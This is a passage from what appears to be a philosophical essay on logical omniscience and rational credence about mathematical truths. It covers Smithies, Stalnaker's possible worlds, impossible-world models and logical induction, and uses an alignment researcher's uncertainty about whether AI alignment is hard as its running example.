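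Smithies adds that if a demon deceives you into seeing a tree that isn't there, you can believe in the tree and still be perfectly rational. But a demon that makes contradictions seem true to you has damaged your rationality.

These examples involve simple logic. Kelly missed a single step, whereas finding the 10³⁰th digit of pi takes more steps than any person could perform. Someone who gets every step they attempt right, and then stops, has not made a mistake like Kelly's. The examples therefore support omniscience as the end point of ever better reasoning, but they don't show that everyone who stops earlier has reasoned badly.

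Smithies argues in detail only for omniscience about logic, though he believes the same reasons extend to arithmetic. The gap between the two is small for claims about finite computations, because the output of any such computation follows by logic from a few basic axioms of arithmetic. A logically omniscient person who was certain of those axioms would therefore also be certain what a fully specified training run produces.

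The requirement can't cover everything that is true in all possible worlds, however. Many philosophers think that water is H₂O in every possible world, but chemists had to discover this by experiment. The word "actually" provides a simpler counterexample. If a coin landed heads this morning, then "the coin actually landed heads" is true in every possible world, because "actually" always refers to our own. Nobody thinks that rationality requires certainty about coins one hasn't seen. Smithies therefore considers a proposal by David Chalmers, in which credences range over the scenarios that ideal reasoning can't conclusively rule out without observation. On this proposal, an ideal reasoner can be unsure whether water is H₂O or how a coin landed, but not whether 91 is prime.

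This version matters for claims about alignment that the axioms of mathematics don't settle, such as the claim that a certain system will never misbehave however long it runs. An ideal reasoner limited to finite proofs might remain unsure of such a claim, but one that could examine infinitely many steps would know whether it was true.

### Savage's worry about the cost of thinking

As Savage complained in 1967, the theory requires someone betting on a remote digit of pi to know the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize.

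A sensible person would ask whether the digit is worth computing. Suppose the ticket costs $4 and pays $10 if the digit is even. With a credence of 0.5, buying it without computing the digit has an expected gain of $1. Someone who computed the digit first would buy only if it was even, for an expected gain of 0.5 × $6 = $3. The computation is therefore worth up to $2. An orthodox Bayesian can't reach this answer, because the theory forbids the credence of 0.5 and requires certainty about the digit, and a person who is already certain gains nothing by computing it.

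A theory that accounted for the effort of thinking might still run into the paradox Savage suspected, because working out how long to think also takes effort.

### Ideal and attainable standards

Defenders of the ideal can reply that it was never meant as advice. A chess move can be a mistake even if no human could have found the better one, and we rank players against a standard that none of them meets. Smithies quotes Christensen's remark that in judging beliefs "we need not grade on effort".

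Smithies also rejects the principle that rationality can require only what people are able to do. People with Capgras delusion can't help believing that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife, but the belief is still irrational. He distinguishes two senses of "ought". In one, people ought to meet the ideal whether or not they can. In the other, which is tied to praise and blame, they ought only to come as close as their abilities allow.

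The two standards can require opposite actions. Suppose you have proved a fairly complicated theorem and checked the proof several times, and you are offered a bet that wins you a nickel if the proof is correct and loses you your $300,000 house if it isn't. The bet is favourable only if the chance of a mistake is below about one in 6 million, and no one checks proofs that reliably. Smithies concludes that the ideal standard requires taking the bet and the ordinary standard requires refusing it.

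Smithies shows that people should not always get their credences as near as possible to the ideal ones, using a list of 50 theorems and 50 statements whose negations are theorems, all so complicated that you can only guess which are which. A credence of 0.5 in each is reasonable and gives a total squared error of 100 × 0.25 = 25. If you imitated the ideal reasoner by choosing 50 at random and becoming certain that they were true and the others false, you would be wrong about 50 statements on average, for a total error of 50. A lucky guesser would end up closer to the ideal credences, but only by reasoning badly. Smithies holds that a credence comes closer to ideal rationality when better reasoning supports it.

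He compares this with Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally the player would shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that he might hit his opponent with the racquet if he went near him. The best thing he can reliably do is leave the court. Similarly, an alignment researcher who rounds her 40% credence to 0 behaves like an ideal reasoner without having the ideal reasoner's knowledge.

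This defence preserves omniscience as an ideal, but in practice we would still rely mostly on the ordinary standard. The axioms of probability allow only a credence of 1 in a theorem and 0 in its negation, so 0.5 has to be justified by some other principle if it is the right credence for someone who can't tell theorems from their negations.

Hintikka's early defence of omniscience tried to connect the ideal more closely to real people. He held that a person who claims to know some premises but denies knowing what follows from them is in an "indefensible" position, because an argument they would accept could show them their mistake (Jago 2006, *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*). Jago objects that some sentences are too long for anyone to read, and that some people reject steps that standard logic allows. Hintikka could instead require only that a proof exists, whether or not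 the person could follow it. But then "indefensible" means only that the conclusion follows from the premises, which doesn't explain why the person should know it. Nobody can show an alignment researcher a proof that settles how hard alignment is, so Hintikka's original criticism doesn't apply to her 40%.

Some philosophers doubt that an ideal reasoner would always be certain of mathematical truths. Suppose a flawless mathematician proves a theorem, and a reliable doctor then tells her that she has taken a drug that makes most people make mistakes in their proofs without noticing. Smithies holds that logical facts themselves justify believing them, and that no evidence can weaken this justification, although evidence may prevent a person from using it properly. On this view, an ideal reasoner would remain certain. But she would then have to conclude, without independent evidence, that the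 drug happened not to affect her proof. If she ought to become less confident instead, even an ideal reasoner will sometimes be uncertain about mathematics.

### Stalnaker's account

In his 1984 book *Inquiry*, Robert Stalnaker explained ignorance of mathematics using possible worlds alone. Nolan's *Impossibility and Impossible Worlds* illustrates the problem using the example of James, who thinks that 87 is prime (it is 3 times 29). No possible world matches his belief, and a rival account adds impossible worlds that do.

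On Stalnaker's account, James is mistaken about the sentence "87 is prime". Words could have had other meanings, and in some possible worlds "87" stands for the number 89, which is prime, so people who say the sentence there are right. James believes that he lives in a world where the sentence expresses a truth. This belief is false but contingent, so a person can have any credence in it without breaking the axioms.

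This also gives Stalnaker an answer to the betting argument. If a ticket pays when a particular sentence expresses a truth, it pays in some possible worlds and not in others, so the buyer isn't certain to lose. The accuracy argument fails for the same reason.

Nolan finds a motive for avoiding impossible worlds in a dialogue that Stalnaker published in 2003. The argument is that if a theory of belief has to distinguish worlds where 123 is prime from worlds where it isn't, then perhaps both kinds of world are possible, and philosophers had too narrow an idea of possibility. Nolan is careful not to claim that Stalnaker endorses this argument.

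The obvious objection to Stalnaker's account is that people can understand every word of a mathematical sentence without knowing whether it is true, as when a number theorist is unsure about a digit of pi. Moreover, if James knows that "87" stands for 87, and that "prime" applies to whole numbers above 1 with no divisors except 1 and themselves, then his knowledge leaves open only worlds where the words have these meanings. "87 is prime" is false in all of those worlds, so on the possible-worlds account of knowledge, he already knows that it is false without having done any arithmetic.

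Stalnaker replies that a mind is divided into parts whose information is kept separate. One part of James's mind may contain what he knows about "87", and another what he knows about "prime". Each part leaves open some worlds where the sentence is true, but together they exclude all such worlds. Calculating combines the information in the parts, which explains how James can learn something without observing anything new.

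This account is plausible for someone who can multiply 3 by 29 but doesn't think of it when asked about primes. It is less plausible for the 10³⁰th digit of pi. The rules for computing pi fit on one page, and a person can understand them and keep them all in mind without knowing that digit. A defender has to say that the information is still divided among several parts of the mind. But if the only evidence of the division is that the person hasn't worked out the answer, the division doesn't explain their ignorance. The account also doesn't determine how to bet when two parts of the same mind have different credences.

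### Three readings of "40% that alignment is hard"

In the earlier example of rich and poor data, the researcher learned that the data were rich but still had a credence of 0.40 that alignment is hard. Her remaining uncertainty was entirely about mathematics.

An orthodox Bayesian counts this 40% as an error, since a perfect reasoner's credence would be 0 or 1. This view preserves the axioms and gives a clear standard for judging her, but it doesn't help her decide what to do. She can't tell which of the two numbers is right, and if she chooses 0 and alignment is hard, her squared error rises from 0.36 to 1. The view also doesn't explain why an experiment on how training generalizes should change her mind about the mathematics, because an ideal reasoner would learn nothing about the mathematics from it.

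On another reading, the researcher's 40% reflects uncertainty only about contingent facts, such as which data laboratories will have or which architecture they will choose. All the worlds she considers are then possible, and she can update on evidence as usual. This reading would fit someone who knew what every method would do with every dataset, but the researcher doesn't know that. She already knows the relevant contingent facts in the example, including the data, the hardware and the standard of alignment. If her uncertainty had been entirely contingent, that knowledge would have taken her credence to 0 or 1, but it is still 40%.

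On Stalnaker's account, a researcher who is unsure whether alignment is hard is unsure which proposition the sentence "alignment is hard" expresses. People are sometimes unsure about this. For example, two researchers may agree that alignment will add 30% to the cost of a system but disagree about whether that counts as hard, and a definition would end their dispute. But Stalnaker needs the uncertainty to remain after everyone has agreed on a definition. If it does, the researcher's credences can obey the probability axioms without impossible worlds, and she can still learn something from a proof.

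On this reading, her credence is no longer connected to the danger she is worried about. If alignment is easy, the worlds that make up her 40% include many where the sentence "alignment is hard" is true only because its words mean something else. AI systems in those worlds may be as easy to align as in the others, so those worlds give her no reason to prepare for systems that misbehave. A defender could reply that a physical computer, unlike a program, might have behaved differently, so there are possible worlds where the laboratory's machine produces a dangerous system because its chips make arithmetic errors. But she can be confident that the chips work and still have a credence of 40%.

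## Models that give credence to impossible worlds

Stalnaker avoided impossible worlds by treating ignorance of mathematics as ignorance of what sentences express. We can also account for a researcher's 40% credence in the hard world by adding impossible worlds to the ones she spreads her credence over. She can then give credence to the hard world as a world where systems misbehave, whether or not it contradicts mathematics.

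In *Are Impossible Worlds Trivial?*, Jago argues for impossible worlds using a version of chess in which a draw counts as a win for Black. It is a mathematical fact that one of the players has a winning strategy at every stage of such a game. If Jago knew everything that followed from the rules, he could win half his games against Garry Kasparov by alternating colours. He couldn't, even though he understands all the words in the rules. For all he can tell, some losing moves are winning ones, though there is no possible world where they win.

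### Worlds as sets of sentences

In 1975, Jaakko Hintikka proposed worlds that logic rules out but that "look possible and hence must be admissible as epistemic alternatives". Bjerring quotes this description in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*.

Veikko Rantala developed the idea in 1982 by dividing worlds into normal and non-normal ones. In a normal world, "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. In a non-normal world, every sentence has its own arbitrary truth value, so "A and B" can be true while A is false. Rantala used only the normal worlds to define what follows from what, which leaves ordinary logic unchanged. The non-normal worlds affect only what people know or believe.

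Francesco Berto and Mark Jago set out a theory of this type for belief in 2019. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Pettigrew, whose accuracy argument supports omniscience, used a similar theory for credences in 2021. He spreads credence over "personally possible worlds", the worlds that a person with limited cognitive resources hasn't yet ruled out.

The simplest version treats a world as a set of sentences, and a sentence is true at a world when it belongs to the set. Jago counts any such set as a world, so a world can be inconsistent, for example by containing both A and "not A", or incomplete, by containing neither. A set can describe a round square, much as an Escher drawing can depict an impossible object, and using it doesn't commit anyone to the existence of round squares.

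### A model of one missed step

Christensen's example of Kelly, who fails to infer that she is in danger, can be modeled with three sentences. Let A be "a grizzly cub is nearby" and B be "Kelly is in danger". The third sentence is "if A then B", which in logic is false only when A is true and B is false. Each world includes or omits each sentence, so there are 2³ = 8 worlds, four of which obey logic. Suppose Kelly gives weight to three of these worlds.

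| World | Sentences true there | Possible? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A; if A then B; B | Yes | 0.2 |
| 2 | If A then B | Yes | 0.1 |
| 3 | A; if A then B | No | 0.7 |

As before, her credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true, so P(A) = 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, P(if A then B) = 1 and P(B) = 0.2. If she gave weight only to possible worlds, P(B) would have to be at least 0.9, because B is true in every possible world where A and "if A then B" are both true. The difference of 0.7 between that minimum and her actual credence in B is the weight of world 3.

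Now suppose Kelly notices the inference. If she deletes world 3 and scales up the other weights to total 1, world 1 gets 2/3 and world 2 gets 1/3. Her credence that a cub is nearby then drops from 0.9 to 0.67, although she has learned nothing about cubs. It makes more sense to add B to world 3, which turns it into world 1. P(A) then stays at 0.9 and P(B) rises to 0.9.

Adding B works because world 3 didn't include any sentence about whether Kelly was in danger. If it had contained "Kelly is not in danger", adding B would have produced an explicit contradiction, and she would have had to give up at least one of the sentences. She can use logic to work out that the sentences can't all be true, but not which one is false. Someone with strong evidence that Kelly is safe might reasonably conclude that the animal isn't a cub.

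### Which laws of probability survive

*Impossible worlds and partial belief* (Elliott 2017) also defines credence as a sum of weights. The laws about sets of worlds still hold, whatever the worlds are like. The set of all worlds has weight 1, the empty set has weight 0, adding worlds to a set never lowers its weight, and the weights of sets with no worlds in common add up. But the laws about sentences can fail, because they also depend on logic to determine which sentences are true together, and logic doesn't constrain which sentences are true at an impossible world.

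| Law about sentences | When any set of sentences can be a world |
|---|---|
| Every credence is between 0 and 1 | Holds |
| A logical truth has credence 1 | Fails, because some worlds omit it |
| A contradiction has credence 0 | Fails, because some worlds contain it |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Fails: the sum is lower if worlds with neither sentence have weight, and higher if worlds with both do |
| If A entails B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | Fails, because some worlds contain A without B |
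| Equivalent sentences have equal credences | Fails, because some worlds contain only one of them |

Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, prove that in general only the first law still constrains probabilities. Elliott notes that P(A) + P(not A) is still at least 1 if every world must contain A or its negation.

A model that includes impossible worlds doesn't have to break all these laws. For the 10³⁰th digit of pi, we can use ten worlds that differ only in that digit and give each a weight of 0.1. Nine of them are impossible. The credences that the digit is even and that it is odd are then 0.5 each, which add up to 1. The only departure from the usual laws is that a mathematical truth, the true statement of what the digit is, has a credence of 0.1 instead of 1.

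### A model that allows any belief

The pi model is sensible because its author chose sensible worlds. If any set of sentences can count as a world, the model can represent any credences, and Elliott gives a recipe for doing so. Suppose we want someone to have a credence of 0.7 in "91 is prime", 0.6 in "91 is not prime" and 0.2 in "0 = 1". We give a weight of 0.2 to a world with all three sentences, 0.4 to a world with the first two, 0.1 to a world with only the first, and the remaining 0.3 to a world with no sentences. Adding up the weights of the worlds that contain each sentence gives the credences we wanted.

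The betting argument also fails. Suppose the person with these credences pays $70 for a ticket on "91 is prime" and $60 for one on "91 is not prime", each paying $100 if its sentence is true. In a possible world exactly one ticket pays and she loses $30, but in a world that contains both sentences, both tickets pay and she makes $70. The purchase therefore doesn't lose money in every world, as the argument requires.

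Elliott also concludes that if the worlds have no logical structure, we could replace a model of full belief with a list of the sentences the person believes. Jago considers the related objection that explaining a sentence's meaning by the sets that contain it only repeats the sentence. He answers that his worlds use a special language in which objects and properties serve as their own names. The world that represents a dog called Bertie as adorable contains Bertie himself, so the explanation involves something outside language. This may be a good answer about meaning, but it does not restrict credences.

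### Why not just use a list?

Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to represent people who don't know everything that follows from what they know, including lists and impossible worlds. In one of their examples, Alice doesn't know whether some number n is prime. Suppose it is.

| Approach | How it represents Alice's ignorance |
|---|---|
| Syntactic | "n is prime" is missing from a list of the sentences she knows |
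| Awareness | n is prime in every world she considers, but she isn't aware of the sentence "n is prime" |
| Algorithmic knowledge | The algorithm she uses to answer questions returns "?" |
| Impossible worlds | She considers one world where n is prime and another where it isn't |

The four approaches are equally expressive if we care only about knowledge. Given any finite list of sentences, however incoherent, each approach can represent someone who knows exactly those sentences. But the awareness approach can sometimes do this only by representing the person as considering no worlds at all, since no possible world makes an incoherent list true.

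Credences rule this out, because weights on worlds can't add up to 1 unless there is at least one world. When Halpern and Pucella add probability to the awareness approach, all the usual laws of probability hold, so Alice's credence that n is prime is 1, even though she doesn't count as knowing it. With impossible worlds, her credence can be 0.5. Putting weights on worlds doesn't affect what lists and algorithms represent, because they don't depend on worlds.

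The authors suggest choosing an approach according to why the person is ignorant. The algorithmic approach suits an eavesdropper who can read encrypted messages only when she has the key, because an analyst can write down the rules she follows. Nobody can write down such rules for an alignment researcher's judgement. The awareness approach suits people who have never thought of a topic, but the researcher has thought a great deal about worlds where alignment is hard. If mathematics settles how hard alignment is, that approach would also give the researcher a credence of 0 or 1. Of the four approaches, only impossible worlds can derive her 40% credence from the weights she puts on the scenarios she has in mind.

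### Credences that no sentence expresses

Elliott's main objection is that weights on worlds produce too many credences. The weights assign a number to each of the 2⁸ = 256 sets of Kelly's eight worlds, but only three of those sets correspond to her three sentences. For example, the four worlds without A have a total weight of 0.1, but none of her sentences is true in exactly those four. Adding "not A" to the language wouldn't help, because some worlds would contain both A and "not A" and others would contain neither.

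Elliott shows that the problem is general. He assumes a language with a sentence for everything a person believes to any degree. If any set of its sentences can be a world, then at least half of the sets of worlds that receive credences correspond to no sentence. The model therefore gives people at least as many inexpressible attitudes as expressible ones.

We could treat the numbers assigned to inexpressible sets as part of the formalism, not as the person's credences. Elliott accepts an inexpressible set in models of full belief, where nothing requires the person to believe it. But probability theory normally assigns credences to a collection of sets that is closed under complements and intersections, and many of its results depend on this. If we keep the closure and require every set to be expressible, then for any sentences A and B, some sentence must be true in exactly the worlds where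 A isn't, and another in exactly the worlds where both A and B are. Elliott argues that these restrictions bring back a strong degree of logical infallibility.

### Bjerring's impossibility result

A natural compromise is to keep impossible worlds but remove those with obvious contradictions. David Lewis described reasoning this way in a letter to Graham Priest, which Bjerring quotes. Lewis reasoned about "subtly impossible situations" and rejected suppositions that led to blatant impossibilities, but admitted that he didn't understand the distinction.

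Bjerring calls a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if someone can derive an explicit contradiction from it in at most one step, using standard rules of logic. For example, in {A; if A then B; not B}, one step gives B, which contradicts "not B". An inconsistent set that needs more steps is subtly inconsistent, such as {A; B; if A then (if B then C); not C}, which needs two.

The result concerns three assumptions:

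- There are impossible worlds.
- Every world is complete, so for each sentence it contains either the sentence or its negation.
- No world is blatantly impossible.

Bjerring proves that they can't all be true. The proof covers propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if".

The two-step example shows why. A complete world that contains those four sentences must contain either "if B then C" or its negation. If it contains "if B then C", one step from B gives C, which contradicts "not C". If it contains the negation, one step from A gives "if B then C", which contradicts the negation. Either way, completing the world turns its two-step contradiction into a one-step one. In general, if a complete world has no one-step contradictions, the truth value of every compound sentence agrees with the truth values of its parts, so the world matches a row of a truth table and is consistent.

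If credence may go only to complete worlds that aren't blatantly impossible, it therefore goes only to logically possible worlds, so every truth of propositional logic gets a credence of 1. This would still hold if "blatant" meant two steps or five, because a longer limit rules out at least as many worlds.

This proof doesn't rule out the ten pi worlds, because propositional logic treats "the digit is 7" as a single unanalysed sentence. Not all ten would remain if each world had to include the full line-by-line computation of the digit. In a correct computation, every line follows from earlier ones by easy arithmetic, so a world that starts correctly and ends with the wrong digit must contain a line that doesn't follow. Bjerring expects similar results for many stronger logics.

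### What incomplete worlds can and can't do

Bjerring thinks the most promising response is to allow incomplete worlds. The two-step set can be a world if it contains neither "if B then C" nor its negation. But a world can't be too incomplete. Anyone who understands "and" would hardly take seriously a world in which "A and B" is true but nothing else is, not even A.

Bjerring and Skipper show in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* that requiring a world to contain everything that follows from its sentences by an obvious step is too strong a fix. If a world contained the premises of a long proof made up of such steps, it would have to contain every line of the proof, including the conclusion. A person who never missed an easy step would be logically omniscient for the same reason.

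Other philosophers require worlds to obey a weaker logic. Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom build impossible worlds by merging possible ones, such as a world where someone is 1.70 metres tall and one where the same person is 1.90 metres tall. Both claims about the person's height are true in the merged world, but their conjunction isn't. Merging is useful for databases with conflicting sources, but it doesn't help with mathematics, because a theorem is true in both original worlds and so in the merged one. Bjerring and Skipper object more generally that a weaker logic makes people omniscient about that logic. A weaker logic also misdescribes a program that searches for proofs in classical logic and runs out of time, because the program is limited by its resources, not its logic.

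### Vague limits and limited steps

Jago accepts worlds with blatant contradictions because he needs them to represent what contradictory sentences mean, but he denies that a rational person ever thinks such a world might be the actual one. In his 2014 book *The Impossible*, he argues that the limit of what such a person can rule out is vague. Removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Similarly, anyone who isn't omniscient must miss an easy consequence somewhere, but there may be no fact about exactly where.

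We can illustrate this with credences. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 easy steps from a premise S₀ to a conclusion S₁₀₀₀. We use 1,000 worlds, each with a weight of 0.001. The first contains only S₀, the second contains S₀ and S₁, and so on up to the last, which contains every statement except S₁₀₀₀. Credence is then 1 in S₀, 0.999 in S₁, 0.5 in S₅₀₀ and 0 in S₁₀₀₀. Each step lowers credence by only 0.001, but together the steps take the person from certainty in the premise to no credence in the conclusion. Each world still fails at an obvious step, so a strict ban on such worlds would rule out this model. The model instead limits how much weight any obvious mistake can have.

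Jago's account also uses proof length to separate obvious impossibilities from subtle ones, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about whether length is a good guide. Adding up 1,000 numbers takes many steps but no insight, while a short proof may depend on a trick that nobody has thought of.

Bjerring and Skipper respond to the collapse by redefining competence. Suppose you believe that it is snowing heavily, and that you should wear a winter jacket when it snows heavily. If someone asks whether you should wear a jacket, you will say yes at once, but you may not have believed it until the question prompted you to infer it. Competent people can therefore reach the easy consequences of their beliefs without already believing them all. Rasmussen argued similarly in 2015 that we can't expect people with limited resources to know everything that follows, but can expect them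 to do some reasoning.

The model has two settings, a set of inference rules and the number n of steps that a person can easily take. Suppose n is 3 and a conclusion is ten steps away from what someone believes. She can reach the third step when asked about it, but not the tenth. If she adds the third step to her beliefs and starts again, she reaches the sixth, then the ninth, and gets to the conclusion on her fourth attempt. The model explains how someone can be competent without being omniscient, but it is a theory of full belief. A theory of credence also has to specify how credence shifts after each step, and Kelly's case shows that it doesn't always shift in the same way.

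### A hard world in one line and in detail

Halpern and Pucella suggest building impossible worlds from short descriptions, because people rarely imagine a world by listing its sentences. In one of their examples, one rule permits female students to play sports and another forbids female faculty members to. The rules contradict each other for a woman who is both a student and a faculty member, but this is easy to miss until someone considers her case. Halpern and Pucella use a simple test to filter out impossible worlds. The test might show that 3 is prime but not that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is. A person who spends more effort can apply a stronger test and remove more worlds.

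Hard worlds can be like this too. In the unjudgeable world, a judge can't learn the result of a computation that is too long to check alone, even with two ideally skilled debaters. The 33-bit debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues shows that this world is impossible, though its one-line description sounds plausible. In the unlearnable world, a learner that fits 100,000 examples with a 1,000-bit rule still usually fails on new examples from the same source. The generalization bound rules this world out.

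Suppose a researcher who knows neither result assigns a credence of 0.25 to the unjudgeable world, 0.15 to the unlearnable world and 0.60 to easy worlds. For simplicity, the example leaves out hard worlds that no theorem excludes.

She then thinks through the unjudgeable world and comes up with the idea behind the protocol, that Alice could write down every step and Bob could point the judge to a faulty one. If the description is true, this must fail, and she can think of three ways it could. She divides the world's 0.25 among them, giving 0.10 to the case where every step is correct but the result is wrong, 0.10 to the case where a step is faulty but an ideal debater can't find it, and 0.05 to the case where Bob points to a step but the judge can't tell whether it is faulty. Each case contradicts either arithmetic or the set-up, in which the debaters are ideal and the judge can check a single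 step. Whenever she notices such a contradiction, she deletes that case and scales up the remaining weights.

| What she has worked out | Unjudgeable | Unlearnable | Easy | Total hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Correct steps can't lead to a wrong result | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| An ideal debater finds any faulty step | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The judge can check the step Bob points to | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

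The one-line world could keep its weight because it was incomplete and didn't specify where the protocol would fail. Every way of filling in that detail makes a contradiction easy to derive, as in Bjerring's proof. The world loses its weight gradually because she examines the versions one at a time.

On the possible-worlds theory, the two hard worlds are the same proposition, since no possible world fits either description. In this model they are distinct because they contain different sentences. Money spent on debate is wasted in the unjudgeable world, though more training data might help there, while in the unlearnable world more data would not help. The proof that rules out one leaves the other in place, and in the example it raises the other's share of the credence from 0.15 to 0.20.

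An impossible world doesn't have to contain everything that follows from its sentences, so an impossible hard world can remain hard. This preserves the distinction even though, in classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including "alignment is easy." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a world where every sentence is true with one just like ours except that a man's T-shirt is both white all over and black all over. Intuitively, the T-shirt world is much closer to reality. A hard world that is wrong only about what a judge can learn is similar, and a researcher can still reason sensibly about everything else in it.

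A disadvantage of deleting worlds is that the researcher's credence depends on where she has looked for contradictions. Suppose that 0.20 of her 0.60 for easy worlds rests on a universal checker that can always tell whether a system is aligned, which Rice's theorem rules out. If she had studied only the easy worlds, she would have deleted that 0.20, and her credence that alignment is hard would have risen from 0.40 to 0.50. Because she studied only the unjudgeable world, it fell to 0.20. If she had studied both, it would have fallen to 0.15/0.55, or about 0.27. The order makes no difference once she has checked every world, but nobody has checked all the worlds they consider, so someone who looks for contradictions only in hard worlds will become too optimistic.

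The starting weights are a separate problem. The researcher gave the unjudgeable world 0.25 because it seemed fairly plausible to her, but the model would also have allowed 0.9.

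## Credences as the revisable estimates of a bounded reasoner

A model that lets a researcher put any weight on an impossible world gives no reason to prefer a weight of 0.25 to one of 0.9. Choosing between them requires a standard that a person can meet without being logically omniscient. Several authors have looked for one by treating a credence in a mathematical claim as an estimate that a person makes in limited time and revises after thinking further. On this view, a 40% credence can be reasonable this year and unreasonable next year, although the mathematics stays the same.

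### Changing your mind without new observations

The statistician I. J. Good recognized in 1950 that standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone. A chess player might give herself a 60% chance of winning, then notice a strong move and raise her estimate to 95%, although nothing on the board has changed.

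Suppose someone writes down a random 100-digit number and asks a mathematician whether it is prime. About one in 230 such numbers is prime.

| What she has worked out | Credence that the number is prime |
|---|---|
| Only that it has 100 digits | 0.4% |
| It ends in 3, so neither 2 nor 5 divides it | 1.1% |
| 3 doesn't divide it | 1.6% |
| 7 doesn't divide it | 1.9% |
| It passes ten rounds of a randomized test | Over 99.99% |

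Half of all whole numbers are even, and no large prime is, so ruling out 2 as a factor doubles the share of primes among the remaining numbers. Ruling out 5 multiplies the share by 5/4, and so on. The last row uses the Miller–Rabin test. A number that isn't prime passes each round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes ten rounds less than once in a million attempts. The number was prime or not from the start, but each credence was good for its stage because it matched the share of primes among random numbers that pass the same checks.

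In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed that people's credences need to be coherent only with what they have worked out. If A entails B, the usual theory requires P(A) ≤ P(B) immediately, but Hacking requires it only after the person discovers the entailment. On his view, someone can coherently be 30% sure that 91 is prime until they work out that 7 × 13 = 91.

Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that discovering an entailment can count as evidence. The standard example is the orbit of Mercury, which drifts in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain. Astronomers had known about the drift long before Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it. Since they were already certain of the drift, updating on it would have changed nothing. The case for Einstein's theory grew much stronger because physicists learned that the theory, T, entails the drift, E. Garber therefore adds "T entails E" to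 the sentences that a person can be unsure about, and requires that E have a probability of 1 given both T and "T entails E".

Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.1 in T. She thinks "T entails E" has a probability of 0.8 if T is true and 0.2 if T is false. When she discovers the entailment, her credence in T rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. Garber's requirement allows these numbers, but it also allows numbers that would make her credence in T fall.

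Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 that credences should obey the laws of probability within a limited collection of sentences, the ones a person is reasoning with at the time. The collection might include "this number is prime" and "this number passed the test", but not the lines of a long calculation that would show whether the number is prime. When the person adds more sentences, the old credences may no longer obey those laws across the larger collection and will then have to change.

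These proposals explain how someone can rationally be uncertain about mathematics, but they put few limits on the credences themselves. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) objects that relaxing the rule about entailment leaves open what credence to have before finding a proof. Until someone factors 91, Hacking's rule allows a credence of 0.9 that it is prime as well as one of 0.001.

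### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues judge a reasoner's credences by whether a betting strategy could keep making money from them. They imagine a market in mathematical sentences, where a share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A price of $0.40 expresses a credence of 40%. A slow theorem prover also adds to a list of proven sentences over time. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

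The traders are computer programs. On day n, each one produces a rule for buying and selling, based on all the prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to produce the rule grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Traders may hold shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues value these shares separately in each world where every sentence proved so far is true. A world here is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that obeys the truth tables for "not", "and", "or" and "if". Many of these worlds are impossible. For example, the truth tables treat "91 is prime" as a single unanalysed sentence, so a world where it is true remains until the proven sentences rule it out.

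A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, counting every day and every world remaining on that day. A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence appears on the list of theorems on day 10, the trader can have lost at most the $5 it has spent by then. From then on, every share it holds is worth $1 in all remaining worlds. After 1,000 days it has spent $500 on shares worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing by $0.50 a day, so these prices fail the test.

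A trader can also profit from sentences that never appear on the list. Suppose a share of some sentence φ is priced at $0.60 and a share of "not φ" at $0.50. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.10. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in each world, so the trader owes $1 and keeps $0.10, without needing any information about φ. If the prices were $0.60 and $0.30 instead, it could buy both shares for $0.90 and be sure of receiving $1. The truth tables exclude worlds where φ and "not φ" are both true. Elliott's models allow them, because any set of sentences can be a world, so in those models the seller could owe $2.

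One mispricing of this kind doesn't disqualify the reasoner, because the trader's gain is limited to $0.10. But if the two prices added up to $1.10 on infinitely many days, the trader could repeat the sale each time, making $100 after 1,000 sales and eventually more than any given amount. So a logical inductor can make an error this large about φ and "not φ" on only finitely many days.

This requirement is weaker than the one in the betting argument for omniscience. By that argument, a credence is irrational if it could lose money to someone who knows more mathematics. A logical inductor may lose money to such a person, as long as no efficient strategy makes unlimited gains at limited risk.

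### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. On day n, their algorithm considers the first n traders on a list that includes every efficient trader. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down each copy's trades so that the copy can't lose more than its budget in any remaining world. It then combines the copies into one large trader, in which the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b). For example, the copy of trader 3 with a budget of $2 has a weight of 1/32.

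The algorithm then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Suppose the trader's rule for φ is to buy 0.7 − p shares at price p, where a negative number means selling. At $0.70 the trader neither buys nor sells, so it can't make a profit. If the trader would buy at every price, the algorithm sets the price at $1, where it can at best break even by buying.

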